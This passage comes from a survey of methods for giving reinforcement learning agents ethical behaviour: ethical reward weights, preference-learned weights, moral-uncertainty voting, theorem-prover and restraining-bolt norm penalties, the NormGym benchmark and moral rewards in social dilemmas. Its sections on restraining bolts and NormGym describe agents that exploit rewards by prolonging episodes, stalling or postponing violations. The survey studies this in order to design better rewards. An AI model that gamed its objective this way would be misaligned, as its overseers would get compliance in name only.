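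With the weight on the right scale, a Q-learning agent learned to use the bin, and its values settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. This confirms the arithmetic, but the game has only three relevant policies, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a crowded street.

### Larger environments

Computing a convex hull takes about n log n times as much computation as ordinary planning, where n is the number of policies on the hull, and it requires a table of states. *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the exact method is infeasible in large environments. Its replacement method uses deep reinforcement learning to train an ethical policy as a reference, then calculates a weight that favours that policy. *An approximate embedding for designing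 ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) develops this method further.

The approach was tested in an enlarged version of a gathering game, in which agents collect apples to survive and can donate their surplus to others. The companion paper, *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2025), acknowledges that the original guarantee rests on strict assumptions and that no known deep learning algorithm preserves it. The weight has to make ethical conduct more rewarding than the most tempting unethical policy. If training never discovers that policy, the calculated weight may be too small to rule it out.

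*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the exact method to more than one moral value. It uses linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, to find a weight for each value.

### Learning the weight from people's answers

A calculated ethical weight always selects the most ethical policy available. People often want a compromise between ethics and task performance, or can recognise the right balance but can't express it as a number. In these cases, MORAL infers the weights from a person's choices between pairs of runs.

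Peschl and colleagues start with every non-negative set of weights up to a fixed length equally likely. They assume that a person prefers run i to run j with probability

P(i over j) = e^(w·r(i)) / (e^(w·r(i)) + e^(w·r(j)))

where w·r(i) is the weighted total of the rewards in run i. Each answer makes some weights more plausible and others less so. Suppose only two sets of weights are possible, 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for ethics, or 0.5 for each, and the person prefers a run worth (9, −1) to one worth (10, −4). The first set gives totals of 7.0 and 7.2, so it predicts this answer with a probability of 45%. The second gives 4 and 3, and predicts it with a probability of 73%. If the two sets were equally likely before, the second now has a probability of 62%.

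The agent trains on the average of the plausible weights. The algorithm repeatedly asks a person to compare two runs, choosing the pair that would rule out the most weights whichever way the person answers. With random questions, 50 answers gave a worse match to the intended balance than 25 answers to questions chosen this way.

In the Emergency test, six lost people wait on a 6 × 6 grid, and the agent earns task reward for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher. A program answered the questions, always choosing the run that saved more people and using time at the extinguisher to break ties. After 25 answers, MORAL saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 on fighting the fire. The comparison method, which learns a single reward from preferences alone, saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 after 1,000 answers. That method had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward and was given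 more answers to compensate, so the gap reflects the value of the missing information as much as the value of keeping rewards separate.

Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt the agent. They used demonstrations from two experts, one who helped people and one who cleaned tiles, both of whom avoided stepping on vases. They then compared pairs of runs for the agent 25 times, always favouring the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because any positive mixture of two rewards that discourage breaking vases also discourages it. This protection disappears if one of the rewards does not depend on vases. When the mixture included a reward for delivering packages, agents that put more weight on deliveries broke more vases.

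Honest mistakes do more damage, and the match to the intended balance became much worse when 10% of the answers were random. Even with 30% random answers, though, well-chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. Programs gave all the answers, so the experiments don't show how consistent real people would be. MORAL also relies on one person to decide the balance between experts, and because it still adds weighted rewards, it can't aim for a policy in a dent such as D.

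In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) also use preferences and demonstrations to learn what agents value.

### Moral theories without a common scale

Asking people for a weight assumes that they know how to compare the rewards. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, consider a designer who is unsure which moral theory is right. The designer gives each theory a *credence*, a probability that it is correct, and each theory scores actions in its own units. The designer could add the scores, weighted by credence, but nobody knows how many units of utilitarian harm equal one unit of broken duty, and whichever theory uses bigger numbers will dominate.

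One of their test cases is a variant of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track where it hits two people, or push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than switching. The table works the case through as a single decision, with X = 5 and a credence of 50% in each theory:

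| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted sum | Sum with deontological scores × 1,000 | Variance vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | −1 | −4 | −2.5 | −2,000.5 | −0.20 |
| Switch | −2 | −1 | **−1.5** | −501 | **0.39** |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | **−2.5** | −0.20 |

Multiplying a theory's scores by 1,000 doesn't change how it compares the actions, but it changes the weighted sum's choice from switching to doing nothing. *Variance voting* avoids this by subtracting each theory's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of its scores before applying the credences. The result is the same whether or not the scores were multiplied. In a longer task, variance voting uses Q-values instead of immediate scores and averages the variance over the states the agent encounters.

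Ecoffet and Lehman's other method, *Nash voting*, trains a separate sub-agent for each theory. Each sub-agent gets the same budget of votes for each episode, and the credences scale the votes. This treats the theories equally, but the sub-agents learn to vote tactically and put all their votes on their preferred option. In the experiments, the theory with the higher credence alone determined the outcome, and apart from minor artefacts the agent never chose to switch. The number of people at risk also made no difference in a simpler dilemma with one decision. It mattered when the agent faced two dilemmas in a row, because a sub-agent could then benefit from saving votes for a more serious case.

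Variance voting handled both problems, but adding an option that neither theory favours can change its result. If the only options are switching, which harms one person, and letting the trolley hit five, a single variance vote favours switching when utilitarianism has a credence above 50%. Now add a doomsday button, which scores −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Neither theory favours pressing it, but it widens the spread of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one victim and five has little effect on the vote. By the same calculation, switching now requires a credence of about 89%. Ecoffet and Lehman found this effect in their trained agents, and Nash voting was immune to it.

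Some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, implies that a deterministic voting rule must sometimes let an irrelevant option change the result or reject an option that every theory prefers, or else let one theory determine every result. Once the spreads stop changing, variance voting is equivalent to training on a weighted sum, with each theory weighted by its credence divided by its spread. Variance voting is therefore a principled way to choose the weights, and the agent still maximises a single number.

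### One number or several

Ghasemi and Crowley object that a single reward hides moral trade-offs. They add that composite rewards depend on scale, because moral theories usually have no common scale. In the robot example with a weight of 1, policy C totals 8 and policy B totals 7, but the totals don't show that C includes a violation. Ghasemi and Crowley recommend a separate reward for each virtue, so that people can inspect the trade-offs and set a minimum for each one.

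*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) makes a stronger case for separate rewards, citing arguments that they may produce aligned behaviour that is difficult or impossible to specify with one number. Policy D is a small example of behaviour that no weighted sum of the two rewards can specify. Vishwanath and colleagues think methods with several objectives or constraints have already been shown to be useful, and want researchers to concentrate on how to represent ethics in them.

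The agent must eventually act, and choosing B over C settles the trade-off even if nobody writes down a weight. Defenders of a single reward can point this out, but it doesn't justify fixing the weight before anyone has seen the options. Someone who saw all four pairs might accept D, or might decide that one violation is too many after seeing how little the robot gains by it. This matters less where ethics has absolute priority, as in the work of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, because the designer has already decided against C and D.

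When the rewards are kept separate, someone still has to choose a policy. Ghasemi and Crowley admit that the Pareto front doesn't determine which one to use. Deschamps and colleagues note that most algorithms of this kind leave the choice to the user, who will find it hard to picture the front when there are more than three objectives.

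## Penalties for breaking written and unwritten rules

Someone has to decide which events count as violations before calculating a weight. This is easy in the Public Civility Game, where the only violation is hitting the other agent. It is harder with a traffic code, which defines its own terms, allows exceptions and includes duties that apply only to people who have already broken another rule. Emery Neufeld of TU Wien, alone and with co-authors, writes such rules in formal logic and uses a program to determine when the agent has broken one.

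### A theorem prover as referee

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld uses a module called a *normative supervisor*. At each training step, it translates the current situation into facts and passes these and the rules to a theorem prover, which works out what follows from them. If the prover can derive that the agent's action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty.

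The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means the logic deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means a rule holds unless a stronger one overrides it. The logic also has rules by which one thing counts as another.

Neufeld tested the method on a Pac-Man agent that eats food pellets while avoiding a ghost. A power pellet briefly scares the ghost, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. Neufeld gave Pac-Man a duty to be benevolent and added the rules that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The prover derives that Pac-Man may not move onto a scared blue ghost's square, although no single rule forbids that move.

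The game used a grid of 5 by 3 squares. Clearing the board earned 500 points, being caught cost 500 and each step cost 1. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and played 1,000 more as a test:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Task reward only, supervisor blocks forbidden moves in the test | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
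| Penalties during training, supervisor blocks forbidden moves in the test | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Penalties reduced ghost-eating to a sixth of its former level. Blocking forbidden moves stopped it completely, but made an agent that had never learned to plan around the ban play very badly. Neufeld compares this to a car that learns only at the gate that it may not cross private land, and then has to turn back. Combining penalties with blocking worked best. Blocking lowered the penalised agent's violation figure from 0.142 to 0.001, so almost all of its remaining violations were avoidable, and training had evidently not reached the best policy.

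Neufeld counts a policy as ethical if it minimises expected penalties, and also proved that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are ethical, because rescaling a reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The size does matter once the designer adds the penalties to the task reward, so Neufeld also tried a method that needs no weight. The agent keeps only the actions with the best compliance value and takes the one with the highest expected task reward. In the test, the agent learned the same policy this way as it did with the weighted sum of task reward and penalties.

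The supervisor failed on *contrary-to-duty* norms, which state what to do once you have broken another norm. Suppose the post office clerk must serve a waiting customer and, failing that, must apologise. It can serve, apologise or stamp a form, but only one at a time, so the prover concludes that the duty to serve forbids the other two. The clerk receives the same penalty for apologising as for stamping, which gives it no reason to apologise. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, instead counts the norms each action breaks, which is two for stamping and one for apologising. The article also introduces a function that replaces the prover, because running the prover at every step is slow.

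### Restraining bolts

The supervisor judges one action at a time, but some norms cover a stretch of time, such as a duty to reach the market before sunset. In 2019 Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed the *restraining bolt*, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The designer writes each requirement in a logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software converts the formula into an automaton, a small chart of states that tracks what has happened so far. For the sunset norm, the automaton starts at "not yet there" and moves to "violated" if the sun sets before the agent arrives. The agent's state includes the automaton's state, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the norm.

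The original restraining bolt rewarded an agent for satisfying a formula. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) showed in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* how an agent can exploit this. An agent satisfies a rule such as "do not cut wood when you are at a tree" at every step it spends away from a tree, so it can keep collecting the compliance reward r by prolonging the episode.

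In one example, a merchant earns 50 for gathering a resource and 100 for selling it. It can obey the rule by selling only ore, or break it by cutting wood as well. It can also stay in a bandit ambush for 15 steps, trying hopelessly to escape and collecting a reward r for each attempt. With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to exceed 103.1 to keep the merchant from cutting wood but stay below 60.0 to keep it from lingering in the ambush, so no value of r does both. In the experiments, agents did get stuck in cycles.

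Their *normative restraining bolt* instead describes the violation and penalizes it. In the same example, any penalty above 103.1 works, because lingering no longer earns anything.

### A duty that follows a breach

Neufeld and colleagues tested the bolts in a game called the Travelling Merchant. The merchant crosses a map, gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. In dangerous areas bandits attack, and the merchant can fight them off or hand over its goods. (It can also try to escape, but this always fails.) One set of norms, "pacifist", has two parts:

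- Stay out of dangerous areas. Each breach costs 5.
- If bandits attack in a dangerous area, hand over the goods. Each breach costs 120.

The second norm is contrary-to-duty. To see how the penalties work, suppose that the merchant's goods are worth 80 at the market, and ignore discounting. The last column shows what would happen if the designer joined both norms into one requirement with a single penalty of 125:

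| Choice | Value of goods | Penalties | Total with two penalties | Total with one penalty of 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round the dangerous area | 80 | 0 | **80** | **80** |
| Goes through and hands over the goods | 0 | 5 | −5 | −125 |
| Goes through and fights | 80 | 5 + 120 | −45 | −45 |

If there is a way around the area, the merchant takes it under either scheme. If there isn't, two separate penalties make it hand over the goods, because −5 is better than −45. With a single penalty, entering the area already breaks the requirement, so the merchant fights because doing so adds no further penalty.

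The trained merchant behaved as the norms require. Neufeld and colleagues forced it through one dangerous area, where it handed over its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, even though the route through it had more resources. This worked because they reset the automaton after each violation. Without the resets, the merchant would have been penalized only once and would have had no reason to avoid the second area.

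The same method handles exceptions to rules. In another test, a merchant was penalized 100 for cutting wood, but a reward of 100 cancelled the penalty when it had no wood, and the merchant cut wood exactly once.

### Ranked norms and what the theorems cover

Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error. A year later, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) gave an algorithm for calculating them. The designer ranks the norms, and the algorithm treats each norm as a separate objective and finds the smallest sufficient penalties, using the same tools as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. For the pacifist norms, it found penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, so the hand-picked values of 5 and 120 were about 1.75 times as large as necessary.

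They call a policy *maximally compliant* if, from every state, no other policy does better on any of the norms. Their four theorems are:

1. A maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of every norm.
2. Such a policy exists if each state offers at least one action that is optimal for all the norms at once. This excludes dilemmas, in which obeying one norm means breaking another.
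3. If the designer ranks the norms, there is always a policy that minimises violations of the top norm, then violations of the second norm among the policies that remain, and so on. This holds even in dilemmas.
4. Every policy that is optimal for the task reward minus the calculated penalties is a policy of this ranked kind.

The theorems, like the guarantee for a calculated weight, apply only to the final, optimal policy. They also use a discounted count of violations. With γ = 0.9, a violation 20 steps from now counts as 0.12, so two of them count for less than one violation now. An agent could therefore minimise the discounted count by postponing violations and end up committing more of them.

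In a test with conflicting norms, the merchant's first duty was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, but the way to the market led through one. When only the ban on dangerous areas applied, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. Stalling can be the easiest way to avoid a penalty, even though the penalty doesn't reward it. With both norms, the merchant crossed the first dangerous area, reached the market in time and avoided the second area.

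The calculated penalties were 15.5 for the sunset norm and 57.5 for the lower-ranked ban, so the size of a penalty does not show how important a norm is. A norm needs a large penalty if breaking it is profitable. The sunset norm presumably needed a smaller one because the profit from selling goods already drew the merchant to the market.

The designer can also switch a norm on or off without retraining, because each norm has its own Q-values. In one test, a permission to cut wood took effect only after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone, cut the second and then stopped. The theorems assume fixed norms, though, so they don't guarantee that the policy will be the best one after a norm changes.

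Even for two norms on this small map, the calculation took about two and a half hours and needed a machine with up to 256 GB of memory.

### Searching for penalties in a larger game

*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) applied the bolts to neural networks and a larger Pac-Man maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. It used DQN, a neural version of Q-learning, and PPO, an actor-critic method. Calculating the penalties was no longer feasible, so the researchers tried 100 settings between 50 and 5,000 for each set of norms.

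They also dropped the strict ranking. A self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions strictly first will never drive if every journey carries some risk of a collision. Their search instead maximises a weighted sum. Each norm contributes b^k × (the share of possible violations avoided), where k is higher for more important norms, and the share of the maximum game score has a weight of 1. They set b to 10. In one test, much larger values slightly improved compliance with the top norm but led to noticeably more violations of the lower one. They offer no new theorem, so the evidence for this version is experimental.

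The norms forbade eating ghosts, required Pac-Man to eat one before reaching 100 points, and required it to stand still for a turn after eating one. The first two conflict and the third is contrary-to-duty. These are the results for PPO, averaged over 20 trained policies:

| Norms in force | Ghosts eaten per game | Games with no ghost eaten by 100 points | Missed pauses per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
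| None | 3.64 | 73% | 3.39 | 85% |
| No ghosts | 0.005 | – | – | 89% |
| No ghosts, but one by 100 points | 1.03 | 3.6% | – | 82% |
| The same, plus a pause after eating | 1.10 | 3.3% | 0.003 | 90% |

With the conflicting norms, Pac-Man typically ate one ghost, the best possible compromise. It learned the contrary-to-duty norm almost perfectly, missing about three pauses in 1,000 games. When the only norm was the ban on eating ghosts, the search produced a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the value of a ghost.

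DQN did well on the simple ban, eating 0.009 ghosts per game, but with the two conflicting norms it won only 18% of its games and missed the 100-point deadline in 41%. When Neufeld and colleagues gave DQN images instead of prepared features, it could still learn single norms but not the conflicting ones. They blame the delay between failing to eat a ghost and the penalty at 100 points.

### An agent guided by reasons

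However carefully a designer sets a penalty, an agent will still break the rule when it gains more than the penalty takes away. In the pacifist example, a merchant with goods worth more than 120 would fight the bandits and accept the penalty. Lisa Dargasz makes a related philosophical objection in the master's thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Using rewards to teach ethics means judging actions purely by their consequences, which tends to build one contested moral theory into the agent.

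She proposes instead an agent that works out its obligations from reasons. It delivers a package across a narrow bridge, where it may push people into the river or find someone drowning. The agent has rules that link a fact to an obligation, such as "someone is in the water, so rescue them", and a ranking for when obligations conflict. If it passes a drowning person because it lacks the relevant rule, a *moral judge*, such as a group of stakeholders, names the reason it overlooked and the agent adds the rule. Separate modules then enforce the obligations. One module can block moves that would push someone off the bridge, while a trained network carries out rescues.

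This design keeps the obligation separate from the delivery reward, so the reward for delivering a valuable package can't outweigh the duty to rescue someone. People can also inspect the rules more easily than a trained network's Q-values. But the network that performs the rescue still learns from a reward, so the designer has to write one that teaches it to rescue people properly. In Dargasz's prototype, a rule-based program acted as the judge, so the experiments did not test whether real people would give consistent reasons.

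### Norms that nobody writes down

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of grid worlds for testing whether agents can infer rules from how others react. A newcomer enters a place such as a café or a bank, along with five to nine other agents, and must reach two goals, such as the counter and then an exit.

Each community follows one of 50 norms. Li and colleagues made the norms arbitrary so that an agent can't guess them from general knowledge. One norm allows movement only on even-numbered turns, another requires a zigzag queue, and a third assigns exits by shirt colour. An agent can break its community's norm, but the agent is then marked for one step with a red X that the others can see.

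Task success gives half a point for each goal. Joint success requires both goals and no violations. Li and colleagues arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm.

They trained a separate DQN agent for each norm, for a million steps in the café. Its reward at each step was

r = 10 × (goal reached) − 0.1 − 5 × (collision) − 20 × (violation)

The agent sees the map, the other agents and the violation marks, but nobody tells it the norm. Li and colleagues tried two networks, a plain one (MLP) and one with layers that pick out local patterns on the map (CNN). They also trained versions without the two penalties, and versions with penalties and a "dense" reward of 6 for each step closer to the goal and −6 for each step away. Each figure below covers 150 test episodes:

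| Network and reward | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Task success, new layouts | Joint success, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no penalties | 100.0% | 6.7% | 23.7% | 2.0% |
| MLP, penalties | 10.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| MLP, penalties and dense reward | 39.0% | 8.7% | 19.0% | 1.3% |
| CNN, no penalties | 98.3% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 4.0% |
| CNN, penalties | 16.0% | 12.7% | 11.3% | 2.0% |
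| CNN, penalties and dense reward | 54.7% | 7.3% | 17.0% | 2.0% |

In the café, the penalties eliminated most of the agents' task success and barely raised joint success. The MLP made two more clean trips out of 150, and the CNN made six more. Li and colleagues trained each network only once per norm, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

They also removed both penalties together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of punishing violations from that of punishing collisions. In a crowded café, the collision penalty could also keep an agent from moving by giving movement a low Q-value.

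### When waiting pays

Li and colleagues chose a violation penalty of 20 because it cancels the reward for both goals. A route that breaks the norm therefore never earns more reward than a route to the same goals that follows it. The penalty is large enough by the standard of the calculated weights, but an agent can also stay where it is.

Suppose a trip takes 20 steps, with the goals reached on steps 10 and 20. The two goals earn 20 and the steps cost 2. The second column applies the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, with a single violation on step 20 or two violations on steps 10 and 20:

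| What the agent does | Plain sum | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the trip with no violations | 18 | 15.6 |
| Makes the trip with one violation | −2 | −0.9 |
| Makes the trip with two violations | −22 | −19.2 |
| Waits | −10 | −10 |

The plain sum for waiting covers a test of 100 steps. The discounted figure assumes that the agent waits forever, which is how the learning algorithm treats an episode that runs out of time. Waiting is worse than a trip with one violation but better than a trip with two. In plain sums, waiting is better once the agent expects more than 1.4 violations per trip.

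This fits the results for different kinds of norm fairly well. An agent that ignores the rule about even-numbered turns breaks it on about 10 of its 20 moves and ends up with −182, so it should prefer to wait. With penalties, neither network reached any goals in the café under the queueing norms or the norms about how and when to move. An agent can break a norm about exits only once per trip, and under the norms about where agents may go, task success was 39% for the MLP and 56% for the CNN.

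The arithmetic doesn't fully explain why task success fell short under the exit norms, though. Even an agent that always used the wrong exit would do better than one that waited, so success should have been close to 100%. A likely reason is that the agents began by moving at random, so they would have constantly run into people and broken norms. This would have made moving look worse than it is for an agent that knows the way.

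On average, the agents waited on about 55% of their steps. Several norms require some of this waiting, but in about a fifth of the episodes the agents only waited. Li and colleagues offer waiting only as a possible explanation for the low task success.

The dense reward supports that explanation. Although it is not potential-based and could in principle change the best policy, steps towards and away from the goal cancel out in a plain sum, so every completed route earns the same bonus, whether or not it breaks the norm. The bonus therefore makes moving more attractive than waiting, but doesn't favour routes that follow the norm. Accordingly, the agents completed far more of their tasks, while joint success in the café barely changed for the MLP and fell for the CNN.

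### Language models under the same norms

Li and colleagues also tested language models, which had only 200 steps in the café to work out each norm. The models wrote down their guesses as they went and kept the final version for the tests. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 55.3% joint success in the café and 51.3% in new layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 44.0% in the café and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24.0%, while none of the four smaller open models exceeded 3.3%.

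When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its joint success rose to 90.7%, so most of its failures had come from not knowing the norm. People scored 88.0%, but this figure uses the best human performance on each of 25 norms, so an average person would score lower.

The language models and the DQN agents cannot be compared directly. Each DQN agent had a million steps to learn a single norm, but could learn it only through its rewards. The language models had far less experience, but their instructions explained the task, the rewards and the penalties.

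The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. An agent that learns this way has to offend people before it learns which behavior offends them. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol treated it as a rule that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. Over 56 steps it saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without punishment, but it revised the rule only after receiving a penalty itself.

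Li and colleagues then tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used reinforcement learning on single moments from the game, rewarding the model for choosing a good permitted action or for judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. They trained on 33 norms and tested on the other 17. Training on judgement alone raised the model's judgement accuracy from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success in the full game stayed at 0%. Training on both tasks gave the highest joint success rate, 13.7%, or seven clean trips out of 51. Even then, the model hardly revised its guesses after seeing other agents punished.

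## Moral payoffs in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Moral theories apply more generally than a traffic code or a café's customs, and a designer can turn some of them into a reward with a one-line formula. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) did this for utilitarian, duty-based and virtue-based ethics, then had the resulting agents play simple games against one another.

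### Greed and fear

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A player then earns 1 more by defecting, whether the partner cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Tennant and colleagues call the motive for defecting greed in the first case and fear in the second. If both players act on these motives, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

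When the game repeats, a partner can retaliate. The strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. With a discount factor of 0.9, always cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while always defecting is worth 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 13. An agent that maximizes only its own score should therefore cooperate with tit-for-tat.

Two agents that are both learning rarely learn to cooperate. Each begins by moving at random, so at first the partner's moves don't depend on what the agent did in the previous round. Defecting therefore earns 1 more per round than cooperating, and both agents can settle on it before either has played against a partner that rewards cooperation.

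### Five moral rewards

Let M be the agent's game payoff in a round and O its partner's. Tennant and colleagues defined these rewards:

- **Utilitarian:** M + O.
- **Deontological:** −ξ if the agent defects after its partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0.
- **Virtue-equality:** 1 − |M − O| / (M + O).
- **Virtue-kindness:** ξ if the agent cooperates, otherwise 0.
- **Virtue-mixed:** β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with the kindness reward scaled down to at most 1.

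They set ξ to 5 and β to 0.5. In their experiments the moral reward replaces the game payoff, so there is no weight between task and ethics to choose. The table gives the rewards for a round in which the partner cooperated the time before. Its last row adds a smaller deontological penalty, of 2, to the game payoff:

| Reward | Both cooperate | Only the partner defects | Only the agent defects | Both defect |
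|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game payoff | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Deontological | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Game payoff and a penalty of 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Cooperating raises the joint payoff by 2 whatever the partner does, so a utilitarian agent always does better by cooperating. In a single round, any deontological penalty above 1 outweighs the 1 gained by defecting. But the penalty applies only if the partner has just cooperated. After the partner defects, an agent with the combined reward again earns 1 more by defecting, so it retaliates much as tit-for-tat does.

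The equality reward is flawed because it scores a payoff of 1 each as highly as 3 each. It rewards the agent for matching its partner, whether both cooperate or both defect.

### Who exploits whom

Tennant and colleagues used Q-learning agents that saw only the two moves of the previous round. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, moving entirely at random at first and not at all by the end, and the researchers repeated this 100 times per pairing. Their payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1, so defecting still earned the agent 1 more, but cooperating raised the joint payoff by only 1. At the end of training the pairs behaved as follows, where "cooperative agents" are the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed ones:

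| Pairing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | Both defect |
| Two cooperative agents | Both cooperate |
| Selfish agent and cooperative agent | The selfish agent exploits the other in 100% of runs |
| Selfish agent and equality agent | Both defect in 100% of runs |
| Two equality agents | Both defect in 50% of runs |
| Equality agent and cooperative agent | The equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs |

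More training wouldn't necessarily protect the utilitarian agent. When a selfish partner exploits it, it gets 1 per round and the partner gets 4, for a total of 5. If it retaliated, the total would fall to 4. Retaliation would raise the total over time only if it led the partner to cooperate, and no agent in these experiments learned to use it that way. The utilitarian reward also depends only on the total, not on how the points are divided, so a total of 50,000 over 10,000 rounds can include only 10,000 for the exploited agent.

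The deontological agent's generosity is stranger, because nothing it learns favors cooperating with a persistent defector. Once its partner has defected, the formula gives 0 for either move. All Q-values start at 0 and cooperating never brings a penalty, so the two moves stay tied at exactly 0 in that situation. The agent cooperated in every run, presumably because of how the program breaks ties, and the opposite convention would have made it retaliate.

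The mixed agent behaved almost exactly like the kind one. Against a partner that always defects, it receives a reward of 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7 for cooperating and 0.5 for defecting. It should therefore start to defect in response once the equality weight β exceeds 0.625, but Tennant and colleagues found that it did so only when β was very high. They attribute the equality agent's exploitation of others to unfinished learning, since it slowly became cooperative in longer runs. Longer training would not stop it from defecting against a selfish partner, because its reward is higher when it matches a defector's move.

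The other two games each remove one motive for defecting. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only greed remains, selfish agents exploited the cooperative agents in 56–57% of runs. In the Stag Hunt, where only fear remains, they did so in at most 43%. Even that is surprisingly high, because a selfish agent there gets 5 for cooperating with a cooperator and only 4 for exploiting it. The random start may explain this. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both earn an average of 3 in both games, so early experience gives a selfish agent no reason to prefer cooperation.

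All of these results come from isolated pairs of agents. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), by the same group, reports that certain types of moral agent can steer selfish agents towards cooperation in a larger population.

### Moral rewards for language models

In 2025 the group applied its method to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. A Q-learning agent's table applies only to the game it was trained on, but a language model receives every game as text, so what it learns in one might affect how it plays another. The group fine-tuned the model with PPO on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using either a moral reward alone or the game payoff plus a moral reward. A model that had first learned a selfish strategy could unlearn it under a moral reward, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player,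 two-move games.

*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to show that the model had generalised. It also argues that focusing on the final move makes it hard to tell why the model chose it. Its method uses written moral dilemmas and rewards the reasoning as well as the decision. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model applied its learned moral framework to unfamiliar dilemmas.

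*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) studies exploitation by training copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, a larger model, with several methods. Agents that learned from the sum of both players' rewards, which is the same as the utilitarian reward, became cooperative. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how agents influence each other's learning, cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma with each other and with a partner that always cooperates, but defected against one that always defects. In another game, they cooperated with the agents trained on summed rewards and avoided exploitation by selfishly trained ones. Agents can evidently learn to cooperate while avoiding exploitation, but the summed reward doesn't reward them for avoiding it.

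Designers can also train an agent without a reward. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates which moves a selfish or a morally motivated player would choose in a version of the game where one player moves first, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to copy them. This avoids the chance outcomes of trial-and-error learning, but the designer must work out the right moves in advance.

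### A rule or a habit

If a player remembers only the previous round, its strategy consists of four probabilities, one for cooperating after each possible pair of moves. Different principles can produce the same four probabilities. For example, a model that always cooperates may have learned to maximise joint welfare, or just to output a particular word.

Swapping the labels on the two moves can help distinguish a model that has learned the utilitarian rule from one that cooperates out of habit. Mutual defection would then give each player 3 and mutual cooperation would give each 1, so the first model would defect while the second would keep cooperating. The test works less well for the deontological reward, whose rule forbids a move called "defect" whether or not it hurts anyone. A model that followed this rule literally would also keep cooperating, even though mutual defection would give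 both players more.

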